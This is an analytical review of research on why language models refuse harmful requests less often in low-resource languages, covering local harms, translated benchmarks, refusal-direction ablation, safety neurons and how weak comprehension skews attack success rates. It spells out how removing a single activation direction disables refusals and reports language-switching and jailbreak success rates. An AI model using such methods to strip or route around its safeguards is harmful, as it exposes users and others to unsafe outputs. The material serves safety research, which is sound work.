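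In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum stated that safety training rarely takes place outside English, and then only in a handful of high-resource languages. It gave no figures, but its members include companies that do this training, so the statement deserves some weight. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) does cite a figure from Meta, which reported that languages other than English made up only 3 per cent of the supervised fine-tuning data for Llama 3. That 3 per cent covers every kind of task, so refusals in any one language can only have been a fraction of it.

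A 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues measured which languages safety research covers. They collected nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops, excluded the 28 per cent that did not concern the safety of language models, and recorded which languages the rest studied. English-only papers outnumbered the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. The imbalance was greatest in work on alignment and on attacks that defeat refusals. Smaller languages mostly appeared in large multilingual tests, without close study of each language. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. About half of the English-only papers did not specify that they studied English.

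Counts of papers are only indirect evidence of what large developers do in private. They matter more for developers of smaller models, who depend on public data. Lemofouet and colleagues also found fewer safety tests for African languages than for the languages of other multilingual regions.

A shortage of data doesn't prove that the shortage causes the gap. If developers had to teach refusal separately in each language, models would refuse almost nothing outside the handful of languages the Forum mentions. But the three models Aziz and colleagues tested still refused 43.9 per cent of harmful requests in low-resource languages. Some of what models learn about refusing in English must carry over, so the strict version of the view is probably wrong. A weaker version is more plausible, in which refusals carry over only in part and the shortfall remains until someone supplies data in the language.

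### Early attempts to supply the data

In 2023, Deng and colleagues tested Self-Defence, a method in which the model writes its own training data in multiple languages. They started with 50 English pairs of prompts and answers, 15 with unsafe requests and 35 with ordinary ones. ChatGPT translated these into nine languages, bringing the total to 500 pairs, and the team fine-tuned ChatGPT on all of them. Its rate of unsafe responses in the nine languages fell from 10.19 to 3.95 per cent. When prompts included an instruction designed to defeat refusals, the rate fell from 80.92 to 60.00 per cent.

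Training on about 150 safety examples removed three-fifths of the unsafe answers to plain requests, without further pretraining. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining sets a firm limit, at least in languages that ChatGPT could already translate into. But extra safety training in English alone might also have helped, and these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from using other languages. As Deng's team raised the share of unsafe requests in the training data, the model became safer but did worse on two tests of general ability. They suspected that the refusals in the data were too short and should have explained more.

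For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write 7,419 harmful prompts instead of relying on translations. The speakers labelled each prompt as a global or a local harm. People everywhere recognise a global harm as harmful, but a reader needs to know the culture or its history to see the full extent of a local one. About a third of the prompts were local, ranging from 19 per cent in Arabic to 49 per cent in Filipino. In English, 42 per cent were local, but English safety data is more likely to cover such harms.

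The team then sampled 100 of these prompts per language, half global and half local, and used another model to produce variations. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. The team trained Aya 23, Cohere's multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, on the results in six languages, with safety data making up 15 per cent of the training mixture. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers cut harmful answers by 56.6 per cent. When the team added direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, the total cut was 54.7 per cent.

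A less expected result was that training only on local harms reduced global harms by 77.8 per cent, about 11.6 points more than training only on global harms did. Training on global harms also reduced local ones, but by less. Global examples were an incomplete substitute for local ones, which supports the case for local data. However, a model that refuses more global harms after training only on local ones has learned more than a list of forbidden topics. All six languages are widely spoken and fairly well resourced, so the experiment provides little evidence about the languages where the gap is widest.

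Lim and colleagues took material in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, from local internet forums and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 25,000 examples. The model's refusal rate rose from 9.3 to 98.5 per cent on unsafe prompts, but only from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent on safe ones. The share of unsafe prompts with toxic answers, according to an automatic classifier, fell from 50.5 to 9.8 per cent. (The model was refusing nearly all of these prompts by then, so the classifier must have flagged some refusals as toxic.) Singlish is close enough to English that poor comprehension probably did not cause the original failures. But the model had no prior explicit safety training, so safety data in standard English might have produced much of the same improvement.

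### Harms that exist only in one place

The Filipino prompts in Aakanksha's collection include a question about why the Badjao should not be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous group in the Philippines whom the education system has left out. A model with perfect Filipino but no knowledge of this history might treat the prompt as an ordinary question and give reasons. Translating English safety data would not help, because it is unlikely to mention the Badjao. The same is true of many slurs, extremist groups and atrocities that are well known in one country and obscure elsewhere.

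Ignorance limits the harm a weak model can do with dangerous technical instructions, because giving them requires specialist knowledge. It offers little protection in these cases, since a model needs very little knowledge to write a fluent paragraph against educating the Badjao.

Some local harms are physical. Lemofouet and colleagues cite Inuwa-Dutse's finding that, in Hausa, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B recommended toxic local products as safe for people. Refusal training would not necessarily fix this, because a question about a household product is not a harmful request, and a safe answer depends on identifying the product as poisonous.

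The Frontier Model Forum separates multilingual weaknesses, where a change of language changes the model's behavior, from multicultural ones, where the local setting changes what counts as harmful. A model can pass a test in Malay and still fail when the same exchange depends on a local idiom or institution. As an example of culture-specific blind spots, the Forum cites an exercise by Singapore's media regulator in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages.

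Several teams have built tests from local material. One of the largest is *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which has 45,000 entries in 12 languages. Some are translations of English safety data, some are adaptations to the local culture, and the rest come from forums, social media and other sources in the language itself. The team consulted local laws for entries about crimes. They also checked a language model's translations of the English data and found errors in 71 per cent of a Bengali sample and 36 per cent of a Malay one. After automatic correction and human review, the rates fell to 12 and 3 per cent. The initial error rates strengthen the doubts about the machine-translated training data that Shen and colleagues used.

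Ning and colleagues give each model a vulnerability score in each language, where lower is safer. GPT-4o scored 15.6 in English, 19.9 in Malay and 24.5 in Bengali, which matches the usual pattern. But it scored 27.6 in Chinese and 30.5 in Hungarian. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better in Thai (5.9) than in English (14.0), and much worse in Chinese (23.5). The amount of web text in a language predicts these results poorly. This may be partly because the native material differs between languages, so a high score in Chinese could mean that the Chinese questions were harder.

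### Local names in the same wording

In *How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026), Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag tried to isolate the effect of local content. To build their dataset, MSafeTemp, they took the harmful words out of each request, translated the remaining frame, and filled the blanks with either generic terms or real local ones, such as the names of groups, institutions and events. Their most controlled test covered twelve languages and kept the wording of the frame fixed except for changes that grammar required. They ran it on Apertus-8B, a Swiss model, and Olmo-3.1-32B, from the Allen Institute for AI. The table gives the attack success rates, with a reworded version for comparison.

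| Version of the request | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Generic terms | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Local terms, same wording | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Local terms, reworded | 13.9% | 14.4% |

Local terms made little difference to how often the models gave harmful answers, but the two versions often succeeded on different requests. Neuwinger and colleagues measured the agreement as

overlap = requests answered harmfully in both versions ÷ requests answered harmfully in at least one

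and got 0.45 for one model and 0.40 for the other. Of the failures that occurred in only one version, about 45 per cent occurred with the local terms. So out of every 100 requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one version, 40 to 45 did so in both, and another 25 or so did so only with local terms. A test that used generic terms alone would have missed that quarter.

Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that translation alone cannot reach these failures. Their data do not establish this, because almost any change to the terms can change the outcome. In another test, on different requests, they tried up to five sets of generic terms in each frame. Olmo-3.1-32B gave a harmful answer in 10.6 per cent of frames with the first set, and in 21.5 per cent with at least one of the sets. Two generic versions of the same request would therefore also disagree fairly often. If local and generic terms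 were interchangeable, the failures confined to one version would split about evenly between the two, and they nearly did. We would need the overlap between two generic versions to know how much of the disagreement comes from local content.

The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because each local version keeps the harm label of the English original, even though naming a real extremist group can make a request more serious. Human raters scored the prompts about 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness and about 4.5 for cultural fit, but they covered only 11 languages, with one or two raters per language.

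### Would a larger model know the local facts?

The additional information in a larger model helps prevent local harms only if the model's refusal training generalizes to local cases. Supporters of scale reasonably reply to the argument from local harms that larger models generally retain more of the obscure facts in their pretraining data. A large enough model may retain information about the Badjao even if no safety example mentions them, and could then generalize from English safety training on prejudice against other minorities. But the same information also makes the model more useful to someone who wants to write convincing local propaganda.

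MSafeTemp offers some evidence on this. The table shows how the attack success rate, averaged over 58 languages, changed when Neuwinger and colleagues replaced translated requests with localised ones. The localised requests may also have been reworded.

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 8B: 10.1% to 12.4% | 70B: 13.1% to 5.9% |
| Olmo | 7B: 21.9% to 27.3% | 32B: 13.7% to 12.1% |
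| Llama | 8B: 15.8% to 13.1% | 70B: 5.2% to 2.6% |

In the Apertus and Olmo families, localising the requests raised the smaller model's rate and lowered the larger one's. In the Llama family it lowered both rates, by about a sixth for the smaller model and by half for the larger. We would expect this pattern if larger models recognised more of the local names.

The evidence is suggestive at best. The larger Olmo and Llama models are also later versions, so only Apertus offers a clean comparison of size. In a later run, the smaller Apertus model's increase was only 1.0 point, with a margin of error that included zero. On a second set of requests, localising lowered the rate for both Apertus models, though again by more for the larger one (5.0 points against 1.9). Local names also fit only some requests, and the translated averages in the table are almost the same as those for the full set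 of translated requests. Some of the difference may therefore come from which requests the team was able to localise.

The LinguaSafe results don't suggest that size alone is enough. DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest open model tested, had a worse average vulnerability score (30.6) than two models with about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 (24.4) and Mistral (26.7). These models come from different developers with different safety training, and the averages combine local and translated material, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of knowing more local facts.

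## The case for one refusal mechanism shared by all languages

Safety training may build a single refusal mechanism that harmful requests in any language can trigger. On this view, a safety gap appears when harmful requests in some languages trigger it too weakly or not at all.

A model can use the same refusal mechanism in every language and still comply with harmful requests in some of them. If it fails to recognize that a request in one language is harmful, it won't refuse, even though the refusal mechanism itself works.

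The view can explain why models, including those that Aziz and colleagues tested, still refuse some harmful requests in languages that their safety training probably left out. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to expect a shared mechanism. It cites earlier findings that models use many of the same internal representations for different languages and often rely on English as a hidden intermediate step. If the word "poison" and its Thai equivalent have similar representations inside the model, one mechanism could respond to both.

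The view is about where the failure happens, so it is compatible with both of the other explanations. A harmful request in Yoruba could fail to trigger a refusal because the model understands Yoruba poorly or because it lacked Yoruba safety examples in training. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Who Bridges Safety?* and argue that limited understanding can't be the explanation. Their example is a model that correctly answered a general-knowledge question and then gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request in the same language. This single example is weak evidence, because recognising a harmful request may take a better command of the language than answering a factual question.

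Researchers can test whether all languages share one refusal mechanism by finding the mechanism using English requests and switching it off. If it is shared, the model should stop refusing in every other language too.

### How to find a refusal direction

Most of the tests use a method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). At each layer, a model represents every token as an activation, a vector of thousands of numbers. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in the space of these vectors, so that the further an activation lies in a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal.

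They started with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in English. In a chat model's input, a few fixed tokens follow the user's instruction and mark the point where the answer should begin. Arditi and colleagues recorded the activations at these tokens, because by then the model has read the whole request but has not started to answer. For each layer and each of these tokens, they computed

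r = (average activation for harmful instructions) − (average activation for harmless instructions)

Averaging cancels out most of what is peculiar to each instruction and leaves the typical difference between the two groups.

This produces one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little effect on anything else. This selection is essential because harmful and harmless instructions differ in many ways, most of which may have nothing to do with refusing.

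To remove the direction from an activation x, they first divided r by its own length to get r̂, a vector of length 1 that points the same way. They then computed

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The number r̂ · x is the component of x along the direction, and after the subtraction it is zero. They did this at every layer and every token, so the direction could not reappear later in the model. Adding it is simpler:

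x′ = x + r

Here they changed only the layer from which r came, again at every token.

Suppose each activation had just two numbers. Harmful instructions average (5, 3) and harmless ones average (1, 0), so their difference is r = (4, 3). Its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, which makes r̂ = (0.8, 0.6). A harmful request with the activation (6, 2) has a component of 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 6 along r̂. Removing that component gives (6, 2) − 6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.2, −1.6). The component along r̂ is now zero, and the model no longer refuses. A harmless request with the activation (2, −1) has a component of 1. Adding r gives it the same activation as the harmful request, (6, 2), and the model now refuses it.

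Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing a single direction in their activations made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore strongly affected refusal in both small and large models, although these tests were in English.

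Removing the direction does not always disable refusal. When Arditi and colleagues removed it permanently from Llama 2 7B, the attack success rate was 79.9 per cent without Meta's default safety instructions in the prompt, but only 22.6 per cent with them. There may also be more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear requests or of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect. The study attributes this to a common core with some features specific to each category, and a common core is enough to support the case for a mechanism shared by all languages.

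### The same direction in fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues translated the English instructions that Arditi's team had used into 13 other languages with Google Translate. The resulting dataset, PolyRefuse, has 572 harmful test requests in each language. Wang's team translated the models' answers back into English and used WildGuard, an open safety classifier, to determine whether each was a refusal.

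Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9 per cent of the harmful requests in English and 82.9 per cent in Yoruba. The rates were 9.6 and 74.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.4 and 56.6 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. Rates in most of the other languages were much closer to those in English, though Llama complied with 25.0 per cent of requests in Japanese and 29.2 per cent in Korean. Ivanova (2026) points out in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that Yoruba is the only one of the 14 languages that is indisputably low-resource, so it has to represent all such languages.

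To find a direction in each language, Wang and colleagues needed a quick way to tell whether a model was about to refuse. They listed the tokens with which it typically begins a refusal, such as "I" in English and "Ich" in German, and computed

refusal score = log(total probability of these tokens) − log(total probability of all other tokens)

for the first token of the answer. A positive score means that the model is more likely than not to open with one of the refusal tokens. Before averaging the activations, they discarded harmful requests with negative scores. This gives a cleaner direction, but it also means that the requests most likely to slip through, which make up the safety gap, had no part in computing it.

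As predicted, removing the English direction raised compliance with harmful requests in every language and model tested, across four model families. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well. The three models tested this way complied with around 90 per cent or more of the harmful requests in nearly all the other languages. Thai is unrelated to English and has its own script, so shared vocabulary is an unlikely explanation.

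Yoruba is the most informative case because it has the largest gap. Removing the English direction from Gemma raised compliance in Yoruba from 57 to 87 per cent, which eliminated about 70 per cent of the refusals. So most of Gemma's refusals in Yoruba depended on the same direction as its refusals in English.

Adding the direction had the opposite effect. In Gemma, adding the English direction reduced compliance to zero in most languages, and from 58 to 28 per cent in Yoruba. This shows that the mechanism can produce refusals in Yoruba when activated. Adding the direction isn't a usable fix, though, because it also makes a model refuse harmless requests, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how often that happened in Yoruba.

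A direction computed from Yoruba requests had little effect in most other languages, although it did somewhat better in Gemma, the model with the most refusals in Yoruba. Ivanova found similarly weak transfer from Bashkir and Tajik, two languages in which Qwen2.5-14B refuses very little. The cause is more likely too few refusals to measure than a different mechanism in these languages, because the English direction does affect refusals in Yoruba.

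For this reason, Wang and colleagues limit their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, in which a model refuses reliably. They apply the term loosely. In their table, they flag compliance rates above 10 per cent as a sign of weakness, yet Qwen2.5-7B complied with 21.0 per cent of the requests in Thai, one of their safety-aligned source languages. This makes the result more impressive in one respect, since the direction evidently also transfers from languages with a moderate gap.

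These experiments mostly test how the model produces refusals, rather than how it recognizes harmful requests. Removing a direction that every refusal depends on would stop refusals in all languages, even if the model processes requests differently in each language before that point.

### Why a gap remains

If all languages share a refusal direction, something else must explain the large differences in compliance between them. Wang and colleagues propose that the directions are parallel but that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English.

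They measured whether two directions a and b are parallel by their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarities between languages were consistently high, at least near the layers that produced the refusal directions.

Cosine similarity ignores length, but length can determine whether the model refuses. In the two-number example, the average harmless request had a component of 0.8 along the refusal direction, and the average harmful one had 5.8. Suppose the model refuses whenever the component is above the midpoint, 3.3. In another language, harmless requests also average (1, 0), but harmful ones average (2.6, 1.2). The difference, (1.6, 1.2), points in the same direction as before but has a length of 2 instead of 5. The average harmful request now has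 a component of only 2.8, which is below 3.3, so the model answers it.

The activations in Wang's study look much like this. Harmful requests that a model answered lay between the harmless requests and the harmful ones it refused. The team also computed the average difference in activations between answered and refused harmful requests in six languages other than English. Subtracting this small difference from the activations of the answered requests reduced compliance from 100 per cent to between 0 and 25 per cent, depending on the language and model. The six languages did not include Yoruba, and some of the figures for Gemma must rest on very few requests, since it had answered only 1.4 per cent of the harmful requests in German.

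The evidence on separation is weaker. Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score, which compares each request's average distance from its own group (a) with its average distance from the other group (b):

score = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

The average is close to 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The table lists these scores beside the compliance rates.

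| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: separation | Llama-3.1-8B: compliance | Gemma-2-9B: separation | Gemma-2-9B: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| Korean | 0.25 | 29.2% | 0.29 | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

English has the best separation in both models, as it does in Qwen2.5-7B. In Gemma, the pattern also holds fairly well among the other languages. Across the eight languages with published scores, the rank correlation between separation and compliance is −0.81, compared with only −0.23 in Qwen. Llama separates Yoruba better than any language except English but complies with most harmful requests in it. German has the worst separation of the six languages but a compliance rate of only 3.5 per cent.

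Wang and colleagues noticed the odd result for Yoruba and suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form such a compact group that the score is fairly good even though the two groups are close together. The measure may also be at fault. It uses distance in every dimension, while refusal, on this view, depends on the component along one direction, so two groups can be far apart in ways that don't affect refusal. It is better to measure that component, as Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) did in *Minionese*. They report that harmful requests in less-resourced languages often fall short of the level needed for refusal.

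Translation may also explain some of the weak signal. Wang and colleagues translated the harmful requests back into English and compared them with the originals. On a scale where 100 means identical in meaning, Yoruba scored 72, the lowest of the 11 languages reported, and the others scored between 82 and 91. A request that lost some of its harmful meaning in translation should lie closer to the harmless ones, and a model that answers it may not be making a mistake.

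Wang and colleagues did not vary the amount of ordinary text or safety training in Yoruba, so even a perfect measurement of the signal couldn't show which shortage weakens it.

### Safety neurons shared with English

A direction describes a model's activity when it refuses, but doesn't identify the weights that produce that activity. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for those weights in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They use "neuron" to mean one row or column of a weight matrix in a model's attention layers, which move information between tokens.

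To measure a neuron's importance, they switched it off and recorded how much the model's output changed:

importance = average of ‖normal output − output without the neuron‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the difference between the two output vectors. In each language, they did this for 802 harmful requests paired with refusals and for 1,000 ordinary requests paired with normal answers. Within each layer, they listed the top 3 per cent of neurons for the harmful requests and struck out any that were also in the top 3 per cent for ordinary ones. More than 90 per cent of the neurons were on both lists, because most of what a model needs to process a harmful request it also needs for any other text. The remainder, less than 0.3 per cent of all the neurons, are the language's safety neurons. The shared safety neurons of Bengali, for example, are those that also appear among the safety neurons of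 English:

shared neurons of a language = safety neurons of that language ∩ safety neurons of English

Zhang and colleagues then disabled the shared neurons and measured the attack success rate in six languages: Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. For comparison, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen neurons. AdvBench-x is a translated version of AdvBench, and MultiJail is the set of requests from Deng and colleagues' study.

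| Test and model | Nothing disabled | Random neurons disabled | Shared neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench-x, Qwen3-8B | 18.1% | 18.4% | 27.6% |
| AdvBench-x, Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3% | 34.4% | 40.7% |
| MultiJail, Qwen3-8B | 22.1% | 23.1% | 34.0% |
| MultiJail, Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1% | 36.5% | 40.7% |

Disabling random neurons made almost no difference, so the shared ones do contribute to refusal in other languages, but only modestly. Disabling all of each language's safety neurons raised the rate on AdvBench-x by 25.9 points in Qwen (from 15.6 to 41.5 per cent) and by 36.8 points in Llama. Disabling only the shared neurons raised it by 9.5 points in Qwen and 6.3 in Llama.

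The comparison isn't exact, because the larger rises are averages over all the tested languages, apparently the same six plus English. But English can't explain the whole difference. Even if both models had answered every English request with their safety neurons disabled, the average rise in the other six languages would have been at least 13.6 points in Qwen and 27 in Llama. A large part of each language's safety therefore seems to depend on neurons outside the shared set, although Zhang and colleagues describe the damage from disabling the shared neurons as comparable to that from disabling all the safety neurons.

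The shared set also varies by language. Zhang and colleagues compare English to the hub of a wheel, with a different spoke for each language. This is a looser kind of sharing than a single mechanism that every language uses in the same way.

They also report that languages with more safety neurons have lower attack success rates, which suggests a shortage of them could explain the gap, but their overlap figures are hard to reconcile with this. In Qwen, 94.2 per cent of the top English neurons were on both lists, compared with 90.8 per cent of the Bengali ones. If the lists are equally long, as the 3 per cent rule implies, Bengali has more safety neurons than English.

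In a follow-up study, Miao and colleagues looked at pathways, meaning links between safety neurons in neighbouring layers, this time using neurons from the feed-forward part of each layer rather than the attention part. Disabling the pathways shared with English raised Qwen3-8B's attack success rate on AdvBench-x from 32.5 to 91.7 per cent, compared with 32.3 per cent for random pathways. This is a much stronger result than the one for shared neurons. But disabling all of a language's safety pathways, including the shared ones, raised the rate only to 82.7 per cent. In Llama, as one would expect, the rate was higher with all the pathways disabled (60.3 per cent) than with only the shared ones disabled (52.7 per cent). Because disabling some of the pathways can do more damage than disabling all of them, these percentages are a poor guide to how much of the mechanism is shared.

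Shi, Shen and colleagues measured the overlap directly in a Qwen model that accepts images and text (*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, 2026). French, Spanish and German shared about 55 to 60 per cent of their safety neurons, but Chinese shared only about 30 to 40 per cent with the European languages. The overlap between languages in a completely shared mechanism should not depend on how closely they are related. Several researchers worked on more than one of these three neuron studies, and two worked on all three, so the studies do not independently confirm one another.

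Other work suggests that languages partly share a refusal mechanism. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) found that when fine-tuning in one language makes a model less safe, the model tends to become less safe in other languages too. However, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that safety features are entangled with language-identity features, to a degree that depends on the model's architecture.

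### A repair that still needs other languages

If refusal depends on English safety neurons, strengthening those neurons should make the model safer in every language. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training only these neurons, about 0.5 per cent of the parameters. On AdvBench-x, the average attack success rate fell from 30.2 to 0.2 per cent in Llama and from 15.6 to 1.1 per cent in Qwen.

However, the training data included the 802 harmful requests and their refusals both in English and in translation into the other languages. With English data alone, Llama's rate fell to 7.2 per cent and Qwen's to 12.2 per cent, but Gemma-2-9B's rose from 7.8 to 42.9 per cent. This is consistent with a shared refusal mechanism, because English examples would strengthen that mechanism without improving the model's ability to recognise harmful requests in other languages. It is equally consistent with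 the view that each language needs its own safety data.

In another test, which separates the two more clearly, they left one language out of the training data and then tested Llama in that language. When they left out Bengali, the success rate of attacks in Bengali still fell from around 70 per cent to 12.8 per cent on AdvBench-x and 15.2 per cent on MultiJail. Refusals learned in the other languages must have carried over to Bengali, which could hardly happen if every language had a separate mechanism.

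It is less clear how much the choice of neurons mattered. When Zhang and colleagues trained randomly chosen neurons on the same multilingual data, Llama's average rate on AdvBench-x still fell from 30.2 to 5.2 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the data. The choice mattered more in Qwen, where the rate fell to 9.6 per cent with random neurons and to 1.1 per cent with the English safety neurons. Shi and colleagues found only a small advantage for safety neurons in their own model. After training, the attack success rate for requests whose harm lay mainly in the image was 6.2 per cent with safety neurons and 7.7 per cent with random ones.

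Zhang and colleagues checked that the trained models kept their general abilities, but they give only a few examples of harmless requests and no over-refusal rate. Some of the improvement, including in Bengali, could therefore have come from the models becoming more likely to refuse any request, harmful or not.

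## How weak language ability distorts safety scores

A model that can't follow a request does little harm, so a low attack success rate can reflect incompetence as well as safety. This complicates any comparison between models of different sizes.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in one language and gives 30 irrelevant answers, 21 harmful ones and 49 refusals. Its attack success rate is 21 per cent, but it understood only 70 of the requests and answered 30 per cent of those harmfully. A larger model understands all 100 requests, refuses 75 and answers 25 harmfully. Its attack success rate is 25 per cent, so it looks less safe, even though the share of understood requests that it answers harmfully has fallen from 30 to 25 per cent. The attack success rate measures how much harm a model does, while the share of understood requests answered harmfully measures how well it refuses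 what it understands. A study that reports only one of these could make scale look good or bad for safety, depending on which it reports.

### From useless answers to refusals

The competence view implies that as models get better at a language, they first give useless answers, then give harmful ones, and finally refuse. The attack success rate would rise and then fall, so a low rate could mean either that a model is too weak in the language to give a useful answer or that it refuses.

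The best evidence that weak language ability distorts safety scores comes from Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*. They gave six models 400 openly harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Two native speakers per language gave a sample of the answers separate scores for harm and comprehension. The table gives the Yoruba results as shares of all requests.

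| Model | Understood | Refused | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 0% | 11% |
| Aya-101 | 28% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 1% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92% | 55% | 6% |

Models with better comprehension gave harmful answers more often, except for Gemini, which understood nearly every prompt and refused more than half of those it understood. Qwen3-32B had the lowest rate of harmful answers only because it understood almost none of the prompts.

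Cohere's Aya-101, which was trained on 101 languages, gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of requests in English and 25 per cent in Yoruba. This gap of −0.35 makes the model look much safer in Yoruba, but it understood only 28 per cent of the requests in Yoruba, compared with 68 per cent in English. If it understood every request that it answered harmfully, it gave harmful answers to 88 per cent of the requests it understood in English and 89 per cent in Yoruba. It refused 5 per cent of requests in English and none in Yoruba. Its apparent advantage in Yoruba therefore comes entirely from failing to understand requests.

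In Pidgin, every model understood at least half of the requests, and those that understood more gave fewer harmful answers (correlation −0.76). In Yoruba, the correlation was only 0.25, which would be consistent with harm first rising with comprehension and then falling.

These results compare six models, not one model at six stages, and in Yoruba only Gemini shows the final fall. With about 120 answers per model in each language, the rates could be off by up to 9 percentage points. The comprehension scores are also imperfect. Llama 3.1 8B gave more harmful answers in Yoruba than the number of requests it was scored as understanding, so its rate of harmful answers per understood request would exceed 100 per cent. GPT-4o mini was scored as understanding only 50 per cent of the English requests but refused 47 per cent of all the English requests, so the annotators probably took many short refusals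 as showing no sign of comprehension.

A comparison within one model family also fits the path. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on requests from HarmBench, another English test set. The larger model gave unsafe answers more often than the smaller one in Swahili (39.5 per cent, against 17.0) but less often in Bengali (15.5 per cent, against 44.5). The rates moved in the same directions on AdvBench. Perhaps the smaller model's Swahili was too weak to produce many harmful answers, while its Bengali was already good enough to do so. This is a guess, because Atil and colleagues did not measure how well the models understood the requests.

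Researchers have observed both the rise and the fall, but in different models and languages. It is still conjecture that every language goes through both, and especially that competence alone causes the fall, without safety training in that language.

### When high-resource languages look less safe

If poor language ability can make a model look safe, models should sometimes appear safer in languages they handle poorly than in English, reversing the usual gap, especially when the models are weak. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found this reversal in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, which tested 59 models with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters on 70 harmful questions in English and six other languages. The average attack success rate was about 39 per cent in English, 26 in Italian, 24 in Chinese, 18 in Korean, 13 in Arabic, 7 in Bengali and 6 in Swahili.

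Many of these models officially support only English. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned some Chinese and Italian from their pretraining data but too little Swahili to produce a coherent answer. This is plausible but not established, because the rates don't distinguish refusals from nonsense. The classifier used to judge the responses was built on Llama 2 and may miss harmful content in Bengali or Swahili.

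Some of the models that support many languages gave harmful answers most often in medium-resource languages. Gemma-3-1B answered 22.9 per cent of the questions harmfully in English, 30.0 per cent in Korean and none in Bengali or Swahili. This resembles the rise and fall in Yoruba, except that here the rate varies across languages within one model. The English and Korean results differ by only five answers, though.

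Atil and colleagues found a similar reversal in larger models when they added techniques for defeating refusals. Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 11.5 per cent of plain HarmBench requests in English and 47.5 per cent in Telugu. With one of the techniques, the rates rose to 99.0 per cent in English and 58.0 per cent in Telugu. The techniques rely on the model understanding unusual instructions, which they suggest models do better in high-resource languages.

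The evidence from images is weaker. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept both images and text in ten languages. In half of the test, the harm lies mainly in the image, and the accompanying question is fairly innocent. The average attack success rate on this half was 34.4 per cent in the high-resource languages and 31.7 per cent in the others. When the harm was in the text, the high-resource languages had the lower rate, as is usual, at 44.1 per cent compared with 47.9 per cent in the others.

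Shi and colleagues argue that models must work out the harmful meaning from the image, including any words in it, and do this better in high-resource languages. In one example, a model gave harmful help with malware in English but misread the Arabic version of the image and gave a harmless, off-target answer. However, the team counted only English and Chinese as high-resource, and poor comprehension is a less obvious explanation for French, German, Spanish and Russian, which are in the other group. The difference between the groups is also under 3 points, and it is reversed in Qwen3-VL, the newest of the three Qwen families tested (26.4 against 29.8 per cent).

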